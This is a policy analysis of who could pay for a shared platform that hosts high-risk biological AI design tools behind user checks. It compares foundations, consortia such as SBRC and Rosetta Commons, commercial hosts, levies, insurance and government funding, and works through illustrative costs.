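Foundations can move fast. Two months after Manifund's approval, IBBIS reported that its specialist was at work. The UK fund for biological resources left at least seven months between its application deadline and the earliest start date. This comparison somewhat overstates the donors' advantage, because hiring one person takes less scrutiny than awarding a grant of up to £1.6 million. Even so, a foundation could plausibly start a small platform while a government was still designing a competition.

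Foundations are also freer to serve users in any country. IBBIS has used its donors' money to approach DNA companies in China, India and Brazil, which a national research agency might struggle to justify to taxpayers. A foundation-funded platform might also reassure scientists who don't want to identify themselves to a government. CEPI is less independent in this respect because so much of its money comes from governments.

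Foundations can start funding quickly, but they are also free to stop. No foundation in these cases has abandoned a safeguarded platform, but none of the platforms has run long enough to show whether one would. Emergencies could also shift priorities. When Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, CEPI mobilised staff and money within days and backed five candidate vaccines. Responding to outbreaks is CEPI's job, and there is no evidence that the engine suffered. But a platform that shares a budget with outbreak response will sometimes have to compete with it for money.

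The small number of specialist donors may be the bigger weakness. Sentinel Bio supports IBBIS, works with CEPI on the engine's safeguards and paid for modelling behind the campaign for DNA screening. It would be an obvious first donor for a shared platform. If Sentinel then changed its strategy or lost its own income, the platform and IBBIS could lose their funding at the same time and would be appealing to the same few remaining donors.

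## Can a membership consortium pay?

A consortium would spread the cost of a platform over dozens of organisations, so the platform would not close if one donor changed its priorities. Members pay annual dues, share a service and govern it together, usually through an elected board or a vote. Hosting is a club good, meaning that the consortium can exclude organisations that don't pay. The safeguards, however, protect everyone, so they may still need another funder.

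No consortium appears to run a safeguarded platform for biological design tools. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium works on biosecurity but doesn't host design tools. Rosetta Commons and OpenFold build design tools and mostly give them away.

### The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), hosted by IBBIS, sets standards for synthesis screening by defining which DNA sequences a manufacturer should treat as suspicious. It grew out of a working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and started in 2024, according to Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*.

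A consortium's members have a commercial reason to pay. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, explain that a manufacturer that flags too many orders loses legitimate customers, while one that flags too few risks a penalty if regulators later disagree with its judgement. An agreed industry definition of dangerous sequences would reduce both risks. Beal and Alexanian know of no current effort in the US, British or EU governments to build a detailed list of such sequences.

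The consortium has produced a useful collection of sequence data. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening programs, which gave matching results for 80.5% of them. Over 11 months, members wrote rules for classifying sequences and used them to settle some of the disputes, reducing the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses and by 10.7% overall. The consortium doesn't publish the full collection, but licenses the data to qualified organisations on terms that limit misuse and help to maintain the collection, so it already practises a form of managed access.

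IBBIS set out the SBRC's finances in a 2026 appeal on Manifund. The consortium has more than 30 member organisations, including all the major providers of screening tools, and collects over $100,000 a year in fees. More than 40 scientific and governance experts advise it and pay no fees. Sentinel Bio agreed in July 2025 to match industry contributions up to $175,000, and IBBIS has claimed more than $140,000 of that. Core funding from Founders Pledge helped pay for three moderators and some contractors in 2026.

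This money lasts until the end of 2026. For 2027, IBBIS is seeking one of three amounts:

| Amount sought | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $539,800 | Standards ready to support mandatory screening by mid-2027 |
| $305,500 | Standards ready by late 2027, with slower work on AI-enabled evasion and with regulators in new regions |
| $162,500 | Some progress, and existing resources maintained until the end of 2027 |

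IBBIS doesn't say whether these sums include members' fees. If they do, $100,000 in fees would cover only about 62% of the cheapest plan and 19% of the most expensive. If the sums come on top of the fees, the same $100,000 would cover only about 38% and 16%.

Beal and Alexanian, who led the consortium when they wrote in 2025, said it planned to sustain itself through user fees. It does not do so yet, but it may be too early to judge. Membership has grown since they counted about two dozen participating organisations, and a consortium in its third year could reasonably need outside money to expand.

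A platform for design tools might find it harder to recruit members. IBBIS expects screening policies to take effect in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union within 12 months, which gives DNA companies a reason to join now. Developers of design tools appear to face no similar prospect of penalties.

### Rosetta Commons and its licence income

Rosetta Commons shows how company money can reach academic developers. Its original product, Rosetta, is software for modelling and designing proteins. Member institutions license their code to the University of Washington, which sells commercial licences and manages the revenue for the participating laboratories, according to Rosetta Commons. An elected board of academic and industry members makes major decisions by majority vote.

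Academic, government and other nonprofit users get Rosetta free. Companies pay according to how many full-time employees they have worldwide, even if only a few use the software. Companies with more than 200 employees that have never held a licence pay 30% of the annual fee in the first year, according to UW CoMotion's licensing page, *Rosetta*. In 2024 Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the University of Washington had licensed Rosetta to 200 commercial entities and more than 60,000 non-commercial users, or about 300 free users for each paying one.

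The income pays for work that research grants tend not to cover. *Better together*, a 2020 account by Rosetta's developers, describes how laboratory heads apply for "mini-grants" to maintain the code, improve it or write documentation. Rosetta Commons also supported two research professors who answered difficult technical questions and an engineer who ran the testing system. Licence revenue bought the test servers and helped pay for meetings and training. A platform could pay a university group in the same way to keep its model working after the original grant ends.

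Rosetta's developers have also hosted a web service, ROSIE, which by 2019 offered 21 modelling methods to more than 7,300 registered users. However, they still listed computing resources for web servers among their challenges, so a successful licensing scheme did not automatically cover the cost of hosting.

Open-source software now threatens Rosetta Commons' licence income. Many of the community's newer tools are open source, so companies can use them without a licence. In an undated Q&A, *RosettaCommons is opening source?*, the organisation said it could see no way to make Rosetta fully open source and keep the same level of support. In *The Future of Rosetta is Now* (2024), it reported that revenue still met its needs but that it had decided to test other sources.

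Rosetta Commons' main experiment is Levitate Bio, a company that sells hosted protein-design software by annual subscription. The nonprofit Rosetta Commons Foundation owns all of it. Gray (2024) explained in *Introducing Rosetta Commons Foundation and Levitate Bio* that profits could flow back to the foundation and support education, conferences and research. Levitate was still working towards profitability in October 2024. The US National Science Foundation is also funding a project to turn Rosetta Commons into a "self-sustainable" open-source organisation, according to the grant title listed with *From Tool to Product* (2026). The consortium has needed public money to adapt, despite having more than twenty years of history and 200 commercial licensees.

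A platform that kept its models' weights private would not face this competition. But most of Rosetta's customers want to design drugs or enzymes, and far fewer would pay for a model of how dangerous viruses evade immunity.

Rosetta Commons has spent some of its income on biosecurity, though not on user verification. Its licensing fund and Sentinel Bio paid for a biosecurity fellow, Samuel Curtis, who started in May 2024 (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Curtis ran workshops and worked on the community survey mentioned earlier. In June 2025 Rosetta Commons advertised a 12-month position for a second fellow.

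The closest thing to a user check is the University of Washington's extra review of requests from China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, which can add a month. The review is a general rule for the university's agreements and doesn't assess how someone might use a design tool.

The members might not vote for stricter checks. When Curtis and colleagues asked the Rosetta community whether safety or security sometimes justifies restricting a tool, opinions ranged widely. A board that answers to a divided membership could easily spend its money on software that everyone wants instead.

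### OpenFold

OpenFold, which recreated AlphaFold 2, is a nonprofit consortium that builds open AI models for biology and drug discovery. It began in February 2022 and had 24 member companies by April 2025, including six global pharmaceutical firms, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Non-Profit AI Consortium Adds Pharma Companies*. In June 2026 OpenFold announced eleven more members, including the Japanese drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the laboratory-software company Benchling. Philanthropic partners also support it. OpenFold appears not to publish its dues, so they can't be compared with what a platform would need.

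Some of OpenFold's support goes to academic developers. Its research fellowship is for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in David Baker's laboratory (OMSF, *Open Molecular Software Foundation’s OpenFold Consortium Launches Research Fellowship*).

OpenFold has grown even though companies can use its models without joining. Nanome (2026), a member that makes molecular-visualisation software, notes that anyone may retrain, fine-tune and build on OpenFold3. Members seem to pay partly for influence over what the consortium builds. Absci, which designs therapeutic antibodies, is working with OpenFold on predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, which is difficult for current models.

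This kind of influence is a weak reason to pay for safeguards. A drug company gets a better product from a better antibody model but gains little from better identity checks on strangers. OpenFold has shown no public sign of paying for user checks, monitoring or risk assessment. That may be reasonable for general structure predictors, but OpenFold would have to change its purpose to host a level 4 model.

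### What each member would pay

If 30 members split the illustrative platform's $2 million annual cost equally, each would pay about $67,000. If 30 SBRC members split $100,000 equally, each would pay about $3,300, so the platform would have to charge twenty times as much.

Other consortia charge more than the SBRC but less than a platform would need. The Alliance for Biosecurity, which represents companies that develop medicines and vaccines against biological threats, charges $2,300 a month, or $27,600 a year. EBRC, the consortium that published Rivera's white paper, charges its largest members $30,000. Dues can also fall when budgets tighten. Perry (2025) announced in *Updates to IIIF Consortium Membership Structure* that a consortium for sharing digital images would cut its full dues from $10,000 to $8,000 for 2026, citing inflation and pressure on institutions' budgets.

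These organisations mainly offer standards, meetings or political representation, which cost less to provide than processors and security engineers, so a member might reasonably pay more for a working service. But $67,000 is cheap only compared with the $284,000 cost of protecting a tool independently, which few laboratories would pay.

If members split the cost equally, a platform would need 67 of them to bring dues down to EBRC's top rate of $30,000. If it could sign up 200 companies, as many as have licensed Rosetta, each would pay $10,000. But a small platform with a few high-risk models may attract few members, and if it had ten, each would owe $200,000.

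### Tiered dues

Charging large organisations more than small ones makes the total easier to raise. EBRC's *Shaping the Future of Engineering Biology* (2024) lists five rates based on number of employees. The table applies them to a hypothetical consortium of 30 companies, then multiplies every rate by five to reach $2 million.

| Employees | Members (illustration) | EBRC dues | Total at EBRC dues | Dues needed | Total needed |
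|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 21–75 | 7 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $175,000 |
| 76–250 | 6 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| 251–500 | 4 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| More than 500 | 8 | $30,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 | $1,200,000 |
| **Total** | **30** | | **$400,000** | | **$2,000,000** |

At EBRC's rates, the consortium would raise only a fifth of what it needs. At five times those rates, a start-up with 15 employees could join for $5,000, but a large drug company would pay $150,000.

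The eight largest members would then provide 60% of the income. If two of them left, the platform would lose $300,000, more than the cost of a full-time employee. A first-year discount like Rosetta's could help recruit large companies, but it would delay the income. If all eight paid 30% of the full fee in their first year, the platform would begin $840,000 short.

### Matching grants

A matching grant gives members a reason to join early, because each payment brings in extra money. If a funder matched dues dollar for dollar, 30 members paying equal dues could each pay about $33,000 a year, and the funder would add $1 million. That is nearly six times the $175,000 maximum of Sentinel Bio's match for the SBRC. A match capped at that amount would reduce each member's dues only from about $67,000 to $61,000.

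A smaller match could pay for the platform's safeguards, which benefit everyone. In the earlier breakdown, safeguards account for about $750,000 of the annual cost, which leaves $1.25 million for hosting and other costs. If a funder added 60 cents for every dollar of dues, members would pay about $42,000 each and the match would cover the safeguards. A host without user checks would then lose its price advantage, though members would still face the forms and delays that the checks involve.

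But a match makes a loss of members worse. If six of the 30 left, the platform would lose $250,000 in dues and $150,000 in matching money, and would probably have to cut some of its safeguards. A fixed grant of $750,000 would avoid this problem, because the funder would pay for safeguards however many members the platform had. A match is therefore better for recruiting members in the first few years than for covering permanent security costs.

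The SBRC's experience is only weak evidence that matching works. IBBIS claimed most of the available money while the consortium was growing, but companies may have joined because screening laws were approaching. A funder would need to know how many companies would have paid without the match.

### Late payment

IBBIS says the SBRC would benefit from extra money partly because of delays in members' payments and the practicalities of invoicing. A platform would have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it bills members $500,000 each quarter and a third of the money arrives three months late. It would be short by about $167,000, or one month's spending, which is more than the $140,000 left over in the illustrative budget.

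The consortium could suspend a late payer's access, but it would still have to pay its security staff. Collecting a reserve at the start would be safer. A reserve of $500,000 would cover a full quarter without income and add about $17,000 to each of 30 members' first-year dues.

### Control by large members

A member that pays $150,000 will expect more influence than one that pays $5,000. EBRC gives every member organisation one council seat, whatever its size, alongside about 30 individual members. Equal seats limit a large company's formal power, but the company can still threaten to leave.

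The danger for a safeguarded platform is that its paying members will weaken the safeguards. A company might want faster approval for its staff, or a lower risk level for a tool it helped develop. Beal and Alexanian acknowledge a similar incentive in DNA screening, where companies have more reason than governments to classify sequences as harmless because this reduces their work. Beal and Alexanian see some benefit in this incentive, since security officials tend to be overcautious, but they expect those officials to review the results.

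The SBRC makes decisions by "rough consensus", which means that members discuss a proposal until nobody has a serious technical objection. It polled members on 22 proposals. They accepted 18 unanimously, and each of the other four drew one contrary vote over a minor concern. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out pressure from large members, because the moderators hold a poll only when members already seem to agree, and the figures don't show who gave way beforehand.

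Decisions about people may also be more contentious than decisions about sequences. The SBRC started with software that already agreed on four-fifths of its cases. Beal and Alexanian note that standards for judging a customer's legitimacy are less well established. A platform could let members control the budget and choose the tools, but have independent reviewers, whose pay doesn't depend on any one member, set risk levels and decide individual approvals.

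### Users who can't afford the dues

If only members' staff could use the platform, a vaccine researcher at a small hospital that couldn't afford membership would be excluded, even if she passed every security check. She might use an unprotected model instead. The platform would also do less for public health in the countries that can least afford to join.

Existing consortia mostly avoid this by charging companies and letting academics in free. Rosetta Commons does so for its software, and EBRC's *Become a Member* lists no fee for individual academics. A platform could do the same at modest cost. If checks and computing cost about $180 a year per user, 500 free users would cost $90,000 a year, or $3,000 for each of 30 paying members. But universities would then have little reason to pay, so nearly all the dues would have to come from companies.

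Free access also doesn't guarantee that people everywhere will benefit, since somebody has to find them and help them apply. The SBRC wants to expand beyond Europe and North America, but work with regulators in new regions is among the first things it would slow down if it raised less than the full amount.

### Competition rules

Many of the likely members compete with one another, and they could break competition law if they used the consortium to fix prices or keep out a rival. Tool developers might also worry about a host with their competitors on its board. Published prices and objective membership criteria would reduce the legal risk, but the consortium would still need legal advice that the $300,000 allowance for legal work, security and audits might not cover.

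Sharing information about users is more delicate. A researcher's requests could reveal which disease or protein a company is studying, so the platform's staff would have to keep those requests from other members. But hosts need to share some information, because a user banned from one platform may apply to another.

The DNA synthesis industry has the same difficulty. Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues explain in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) that a buyer can split a suspicious order among several manufacturers so that none of them sees the whole. Existing consortia have helped companies agree on standards, but they often have no system for sharing the information that would expose such a buyer.

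Seltzer and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" network that would protect companies from liability when they share security information under agreed rules. They base it on a US aviation network through which companies share safety data. They recommend collecting as little information as possible and using strong cybersecurity and privacy protections. They warn that a badly designed network could expose companies to legal claims or antitrust risks, or put them at a competitive disadvantage.

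One shared platform would need such a network less than twenty separate hosts would, because it could see all of a user's requests to its own tools. It would still need one to exchange warnings with other hosts and with DNA manufacturers. Members could write the data-sharing agreements themselves, but only governments could provide legal protection that also binds outsiders.

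## Should companies pay?

Companies would pay most of a consortium's dues, but only if they chose to join. Two arguments support asking more of them, and each applies to different companies.

One argument for making companies pay is that those who profit from the tools should help make them safe. Commercial hosts sell access to models that university researchers built and released for free. According to Neurosnap's *One platform for computational science*, the company offers more than 100 tools, many from open-source research projects, and pays the original developers no royalties. Neurosnap says that authors often gain citations and that it sometimes sponsors research.

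The other argument is that those who add to the risk should pay to reduce it. This applies most naturally to companies that develop general-purpose AI, since their models could help an inexperienced attacker operate a specialised design tool. If the principle were applied strictly, university groups that built some of the riskier tools would also have to pay, even though they earn nothing from those tools.

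James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience thinks everyone involved has "a vested interest" in legitimate use, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). He may be right, but a company with that interest can still leave its competitors to pay for shared infrastructure.

### What commercial hosts charge

The simplest way for companies to pay is to buy hosting at a price that includes the cost of safeguards. A market for hosting already exists. Neurosnap sells computing credits at $1 each and subscriptions from $13.99 to $129.99 a month. According to Tamarind Bio's *Pricing*, the company offers ten free jobs a month and quotes individual prices for anything larger, based on computing time and features. Its catalogue includes the protein-design tools RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN.

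Benchling's Model Hub runs structure predictors, including AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold3, inside the software biotech companies use for their laboratory records. A prediction costs 25 credits, and Benchling's main subscriptions include 1,000 to 10,000 credits a month, enough for 40 to 400 predictions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges by the "experiment unit". According to its *Amazon Bio Discovery Pricing*, one unit covers a run in which five models produce 50 designs for one target.

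| Host | Free or included use | Published price | Published user check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosnap | One starter credit | $1 a credit, or $13.99–$129.99 a month | Valid email address |
| Tamarind Bio | 10 jobs a month | By quotation | None on its pricing page |
| Benchling | 40–400 predictions a month | Part of a wider subscription | Access through the customer's Benchling account |
| AWS | 5 units a month for academics | $360–$4,284 a month | Email or social login, or a verified academic email for the free plan |

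Hosts may carry out checks that they don't advertise. Light checks are also enough for most hosted tools under the NTI framework. A laboratory-tested protein design tool such as RFdiffusion might need stricter checks, but anyone can download it, so a strict check at Tamarind Bio would achieve little.

Carter and Butchello note that companies did not build these services to reduce biosecurity risks, but that their access practices may meet some of the same needs. Model Hub, for example, logs every run with its inputs, results and time, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *Benchling Launches Model Hub, Putting Scientific AI Models Inside the R&D Workflow*. Scientists want the log to trace results, but an investigator could also use it after a suspected misuse. A customer's administrators can also decide who has access, and they know their colleagues better than an outside reviewer would.

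However, a company that keeps a log isn't necessarily obliged to read it. Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* (2026) disclaim any duty to monitor or supervise the outside models they cover. Under the same terms, the company Boltz may use a customer's inputs only to produce the requested output and must delete both within 30 days. Read literally, these limits rule out screening requests for biosecurity risks. Drug companies value the confidentiality that the limits provide.

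Automated screening might resolve part of this conflict, because nobody would have to read an ordinary request. *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* (Yassif, Teran and Palmer) describes a filter for tools that design binding proteins. It flags the protein a user wants to bind if it resembles a known target where interference could harm human health. Checking the target is easier than judging a design that has never existed. The filter is only a proof of concept and needs a better database of harmful targets.

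### Could hosting fees cover the safeguards?

A popular commercial service could probably afford safeguards. Benchling, for example, has more than 1,300 corporate customers. If they split the illustrative platform's safeguard costs of $750,000 a year, each would pay about $577 a year, or 13% of the price of a year's subscription to AWS's cheapest paid plan.

A separate platform for a few dangerous models would struggle to raise $2 million a year from customers. It would need about 463 of them at the AWS price of $360 a month, and a model of how viruses evade immunity is unlikely to attract that many. Adding protected tools to a large existing service makes more financial sense, because its other customers could help cover the cost.

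A university might buy such hosting directly. Tamarind Bio's enterprise plan, for example, hosts customers' own models and offers custom security audits. The university would still need someone to pay the bill, set the risk level and decide who may use the model.

### Free access from a developer

Some developers pay for hosting themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* is free for noncommercial research. Its original limit of ten predictions a day drew protests. The limit had risen to 20 by November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), and is 30 according to training material from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute.

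This is a substantial gift. If each prediction takes five minutes on a processor that costs $3 an hour, a researcher who used the full quota every day would cost Google DeepMind $7.50 a day. A thousand such researchers would cost $2.7 million a year, more than the whole illustrative platform.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives free access to fewer people and checks them more closely. Approved developers of defences against biological threats can use GPT-Rosalind, which could help researchers interpret data or use more specialised tools. One of the first developers approved was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to screen DNA orders. The programme is open to qualified applicants worldwide.

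OpenAI asks applicants to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* who is involved, what they plan to do and how they will share the results. The application form also has sections on biosecurity and on security and access controls. OpenAI therefore asks for a specific project, which the NTI framework requires only from people who want to download a level 4 model. The form shows that a company will sometimes run demanding checks that no law requires. It is weaker evidence that applicants tolerate them, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many apply, withdraw or fail.

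Neither service solves the university developer's problem, because each hosts its sponsor's own models. Companies could instead contribute computing credits or staff time to a shared platform. Free computing would save the illustrative platform only about $210,000 a year, while the loan of two security engineers would save it $400,000.

### Payment in data

Through TuneLab, a service launched in September 2025, Eli Lilly gives selected biotech companies access to its drug-discovery models in exchange for training data instead of money. The companies' data should improve the models for everyone. Lilly estimates that the data behind the first version cost more than $1 billion to produce, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*.

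Biotechs don't want to hand their unpublished results to a large competitor, so TuneLab uses federated learning. In a typical system of this kind, each company receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own computers, and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A central server combines these changes into an improved model and distributes it for the next round. An outside company hosts TuneLab, which gives the biotechs some further assurance. Benchling's *Ecosystem extensibility* now advertises TuneLab's federated learning to Benchling's customers.

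A safeguarded platform could attract users with a similar bargain, and they might return laboratory measurements of the designs they had tested. But those measurements wouldn't provide money for a security engineer's salary unless some company was willing to buy a model improved with them. Lilly's billion-dollar figure is also what the data cost to produce, which may differ greatly from what anyone else would pay for them.

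Having companies contribute data instead of money could make the safety problem worse for dangerous pathogens. New experimental data raise a tool's level in the NTI framework, so a platform that collected them from every user would gradually make its models more hazardous. Federated learning would keep the original records at each laboratory, but the shared weights would still contain what the model learned from them. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. Contributing data therefore suits ordinary drug discovery much better than the high-risk tools that most need protection.

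### A compulsory levy

Under a levy, companies could not free-ride by declining to pay. Suppose a government charged companies 0.1% of their revenue and gave the money to the platform. To raise $2 million, it would need to apply the levy to $2 billion of revenue ($2 million / 0.001). Whether such a low rate would raise enough depends on which revenue counts.

Neurosnap advertises more than 50,000 users. If every one of them paid for its $129.99 monthly plan, the company would earn about $78 million a year. That estimate is very generous, because many academics use cheaper plans or pay nothing. Even so, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise only $78,000.

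| Annual revenue charged (illustration) | Raised by a 0.1% levy | Rate needed to raise $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $78 million, the generous estimate for Neurosnap | $78,000 | 2.6% |
| $500 million | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | 0.004% |

Hosting revenue is the most clearly connected to the tools, but it is probably too small for such a low rate to raise enough money. Charging it would also have the perverse effect of making hosted access slightly more expensive while open weights stayed free to download, even though downloads give society less control. A 0.1% charge would add a negligible 36 cents to a $360 monthly plan, but a 2.6% charge would add more than $9.

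Drug sales are a far larger base for a levy. At the 0.1% rate, one company with $50 billion in sales could pay for 25 illustrative platforms. But most of that revenue might come from medicines that predate the tools, and it would be hard to determine how much a design model contributed to a new one. A levy limited to AI-designed products would give companies a reason to understate their use of AI.

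General-purpose AI companies also have large revenues. Most of their customers use the models for work unrelated to biology, so the case for charging these companies rests more on risk than on profit. A government could charge only companies whose models exceed a set level of biological capability, but it would need a reliable test of that capability. DNA manufacturers already pay to screen orders, so a levy on them could charge them twice for the same protection.

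Exempting companies with good safeguards would reward the right behaviour, but the platform's income would shrink as more companies qualified, while its security staff would cost as much as before. A broad levy at a very low rate would provide steadier income, and it would spread the cost among companies that have little to do with the danger.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would make a company pay for harm after it happened, in the hope that the company would take more care beforehand. Current contracts mostly reduce the company's liability. Under Benchling's terms, Boltz's total liability to a customer can't exceed the fees for the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence or fraud. The customer must also protect Benchling against claims by outsiders that arise from the model's output.

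The victims of an epidemic haven't signed such a contract, so these caps wouldn't bind them. But they would have to prove that a particular tool contributed to the attack, and that the company was either careless or legally responsible even without carelessness. The signed design records that NTI and Lattice Automation have prototyped could help show which tool was used, if the attacker had used one that creates them.

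A harder problem is that the possible loss can be more than a company is able to pay. In the hypothetical attack used earlier, the platform cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 5 in a million, a benefit worth $5 million a year. A company that had to pay for the entire catastrophe would spend $2 million for that reduction. But a company with $100 million of assets can lose only $100 million before it goes bankrupt, so the same reduction is worth just $500 a year to it.

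Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because the insurer pays when the company can't. If the premium reflected the risk exactly, the platform would save the company $5,000 a year on $1 billion of cover. The cover would have to reach $400 billion for the saving to match the platform's $2 million cost. Insurers are unlikely to offer a small host that much cover, and they have no record of such attacks from which to set a premium.

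Insurance might work better through its conditions than its price. An insurer could refuse to cover a host that didn't verify users or test its security, much as a property insurer may insist on locks. The host would then have to buy those services, perhaps from a shared platform. If liability extended to free releases, a university laboratory might withhold a useful model because it couldn't afford the insurance, so the platform would need to include insurance in its service.

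### Checks that deter customers

Companies object to user checks mainly because customers dislike them. In the earlier illustration, an honest researcher would save the equivalent of about $1,125 a year by moving to a host without safeguards, mostly in time rather than money.

Companies already verify some customers for commercial reasons, which lowers the extra cost. AWS confirms an academic email address before it gives away five units a month, because those units would otherwise sell for $360. Neurosnap gives verified academics a 10% discount on credits. Google DeepMind limits AlphaFold 3's weights to noncommercial users and, in its request form, *AlphaFold 3*, reserves the right to refuse anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers free subscriptions to verified heads of research groups, who can add their teams. In effect, the group leader vouches for the others, which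 is a smaller version of the institutional vouching that Feldman and colleagues propose.

These checks are meant to protect revenue, so they are poor at identifying dangerous users. AWS looks more closely at an academic who wants a free plan than at a customer who pays full price, who can sign up with a social login. Still, a host that already has software for verifying affiliations could use it to check everyone who requests a high-risk tool, without checking its ordinary customers. A common rule for all hosts would prevent a less careful host from attracting those users, provided that they couldn't download the same tool.

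### Free services that shrink or stop

A company can also withdraw what it gives. Neurosnap's *Zero Code Computational Biology*, which appears to be an older version of its home page, lists a free plan with three credits every month. The current free plan has one credit to start with. The monthly price of the professional plan also rose from $79.99 to $129.99, but its credits only from 60 to 75. In this example, a commercial host cut its free plan rather than closing a safeguarded service. Anthropic's offer to scientists is temporary from the start, with promotional pricing for 12 months.

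In a more serious change, Google DeepMind dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, but AlphaFold Server and the public database have so far remained available, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. A free service can also lose value without closing. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, says its newer system outperforms AlphaFold 3 on four drug-design tasks, according to Clinical Laboratory International, but it keeps that system private.

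A platform could protect itself by asking sponsors for several years' money in advance, which Microsoft's endowment for sensitive materials provides on a smaller scale. It could also require long notice before a sponsor leaves and keep a second host ready to take the models. Benchling's terms give customers much less protection, because they let Benchling discontinue a Boltz model without liability.

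### Influence over the rules

Whoever pays for a service usually decides who may use it and for what. When AlphaFold Server opened, users couldn't use it to predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (The Decoder, 2024). The company also carried out its own biosecurity review and concluded that it could release the model safely (Google DeepMind, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, 2024). The conclusion may well have been right, but the company had an interest in reaching it.

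OpenAI has similar freedom with GPT-Rosalind. Buntz (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company was setting its own terms for early government access. The conflict of interest would be greater on a shared platform, because a sponsor could influence the rules for other developers' tools as well as its own. It might press for quick approval of its customers, or for restrictions that made a free academic rival harder to use.

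A company's right to set terms for its own product is hard to dispute. A shared platform or a consortium could use independent reviewers to limit a sponsor's influence. A levy or a gift made in advance would protect those reviewers better than an annual donation, because the sponsor couldn't threaten to stop paying.

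## Should governments pay?

To impose a levy, a government has to decide which companies to charge and how much. General taxation avoids that decision, because everyone pays for protection they all receive. The cost is also small for a large country. In the US, $2 million a year is less than one cent per resident.

### The case for tax funding

Private funders have a reason to pay for hosting but little reason to pay for strangers' safety. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to biodefence in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study published in August. They think private funders will never pay for enough misuse assessment, study of classified threats or countermeasure design, because this work has "no commercial market and no philanthropic mission fit".

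Philanthropy can pay for some misuse assessment, as Sentinel Bio and CEPI already do. The case for government funding is stronger when the threats are classified. A reviewer who knows what past weapons programmes tried can judge a model better than one who doesn't, and a foundation can't buy that knowledge.

Taxes cost society more than the money they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax cost society $1.50, the illustrative platform would have to cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 3 in a million, instead of 2 in a million, to pay for itself. This weakens the case for government funding only slightly.

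A bigger problem is that governments can free-ride on one another. Suppose 12 of the 20 universities in the earlier example are American and three are British, and each still gains $150,000 a year from hosting. Suppose also that the $5 million safety benefit in the hypothetical attack example is spread in proportion to national income. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world's income and the United Kingdom about 3%.

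| Country (illustration) | Safety benefit | Value of hosting | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.25 million | $1.8 million | $3.05 million |
| United Kingdom | $0.15 million | $0.45 million | $0.6 million |
| All others | $3.6 million | $0.75 million | $4.35 million |
| **World** | **$5 million** | **$3 million** | **$8 million** |

On these invented figures, the United States would gain more than it spent even if it paid the whole $2 million. The United Kingdom would not, although the world would gain four times the cost. More than half of the American gain comes from hosting, so Congress might prefer a service for Americans only. Excluding foreign users would save little, since each extra user costs about $180 a year, and foreign laboratories that were shut out might release their models openly.

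### National laboratories as hosts

Rivera doubts that most current tools need managed access, but recommends in the EBRC white paper that the US Department of Energy pay its national laboratories to prepare for riskier ones. The laboratories would host high-risk models for academics and other groups with few resources. Users' level of access would depend on their institution and purpose. Rivera chose these laboratories because they already own large computers and know how to protect classified research.

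Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has some of what a shared platform would need. The lab says its Citadel framework lets researchers use health records, personal information and export-controlled data on its supercomputers. But Citadel protects data that approved projects bring to the machine. A platform would have to answer requests from thousands of people at any hour, whereas supercomputers normally work through a queue of large jobs. Oak Ridge would probably need a separate service and new staff to run it.

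The new staff could still cost less than they would elsewhere. If a laboratory had spare processors, an available security engineer, and its own lawyers and auditors, the illustrative platform would need about $1.15 million a year in new funding instead of $1.86 million. The national laboratories that Carter and Butchello interviewed reported no trouble with resources, but they dealt with a limited circle of collaborators and agencies, so their experience may not carry over to handling thousands of unfamiliar applicants.

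As of early December 2026, no national laboratory appears to offer such a service to university developers.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data, models and training. The US National Science Foundation leads it and launched a pilot in January 2024. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health led a branch of the pilot, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs privacy and security. Rivera suggests that NAIRR Secure copy the one-time "passport" check that All of Us uses.

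NAIRR Secure initially relied on Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that the Department of Energy had planned to retire at the end of 2023. The department kept Summit running only until October 2024, according to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024).

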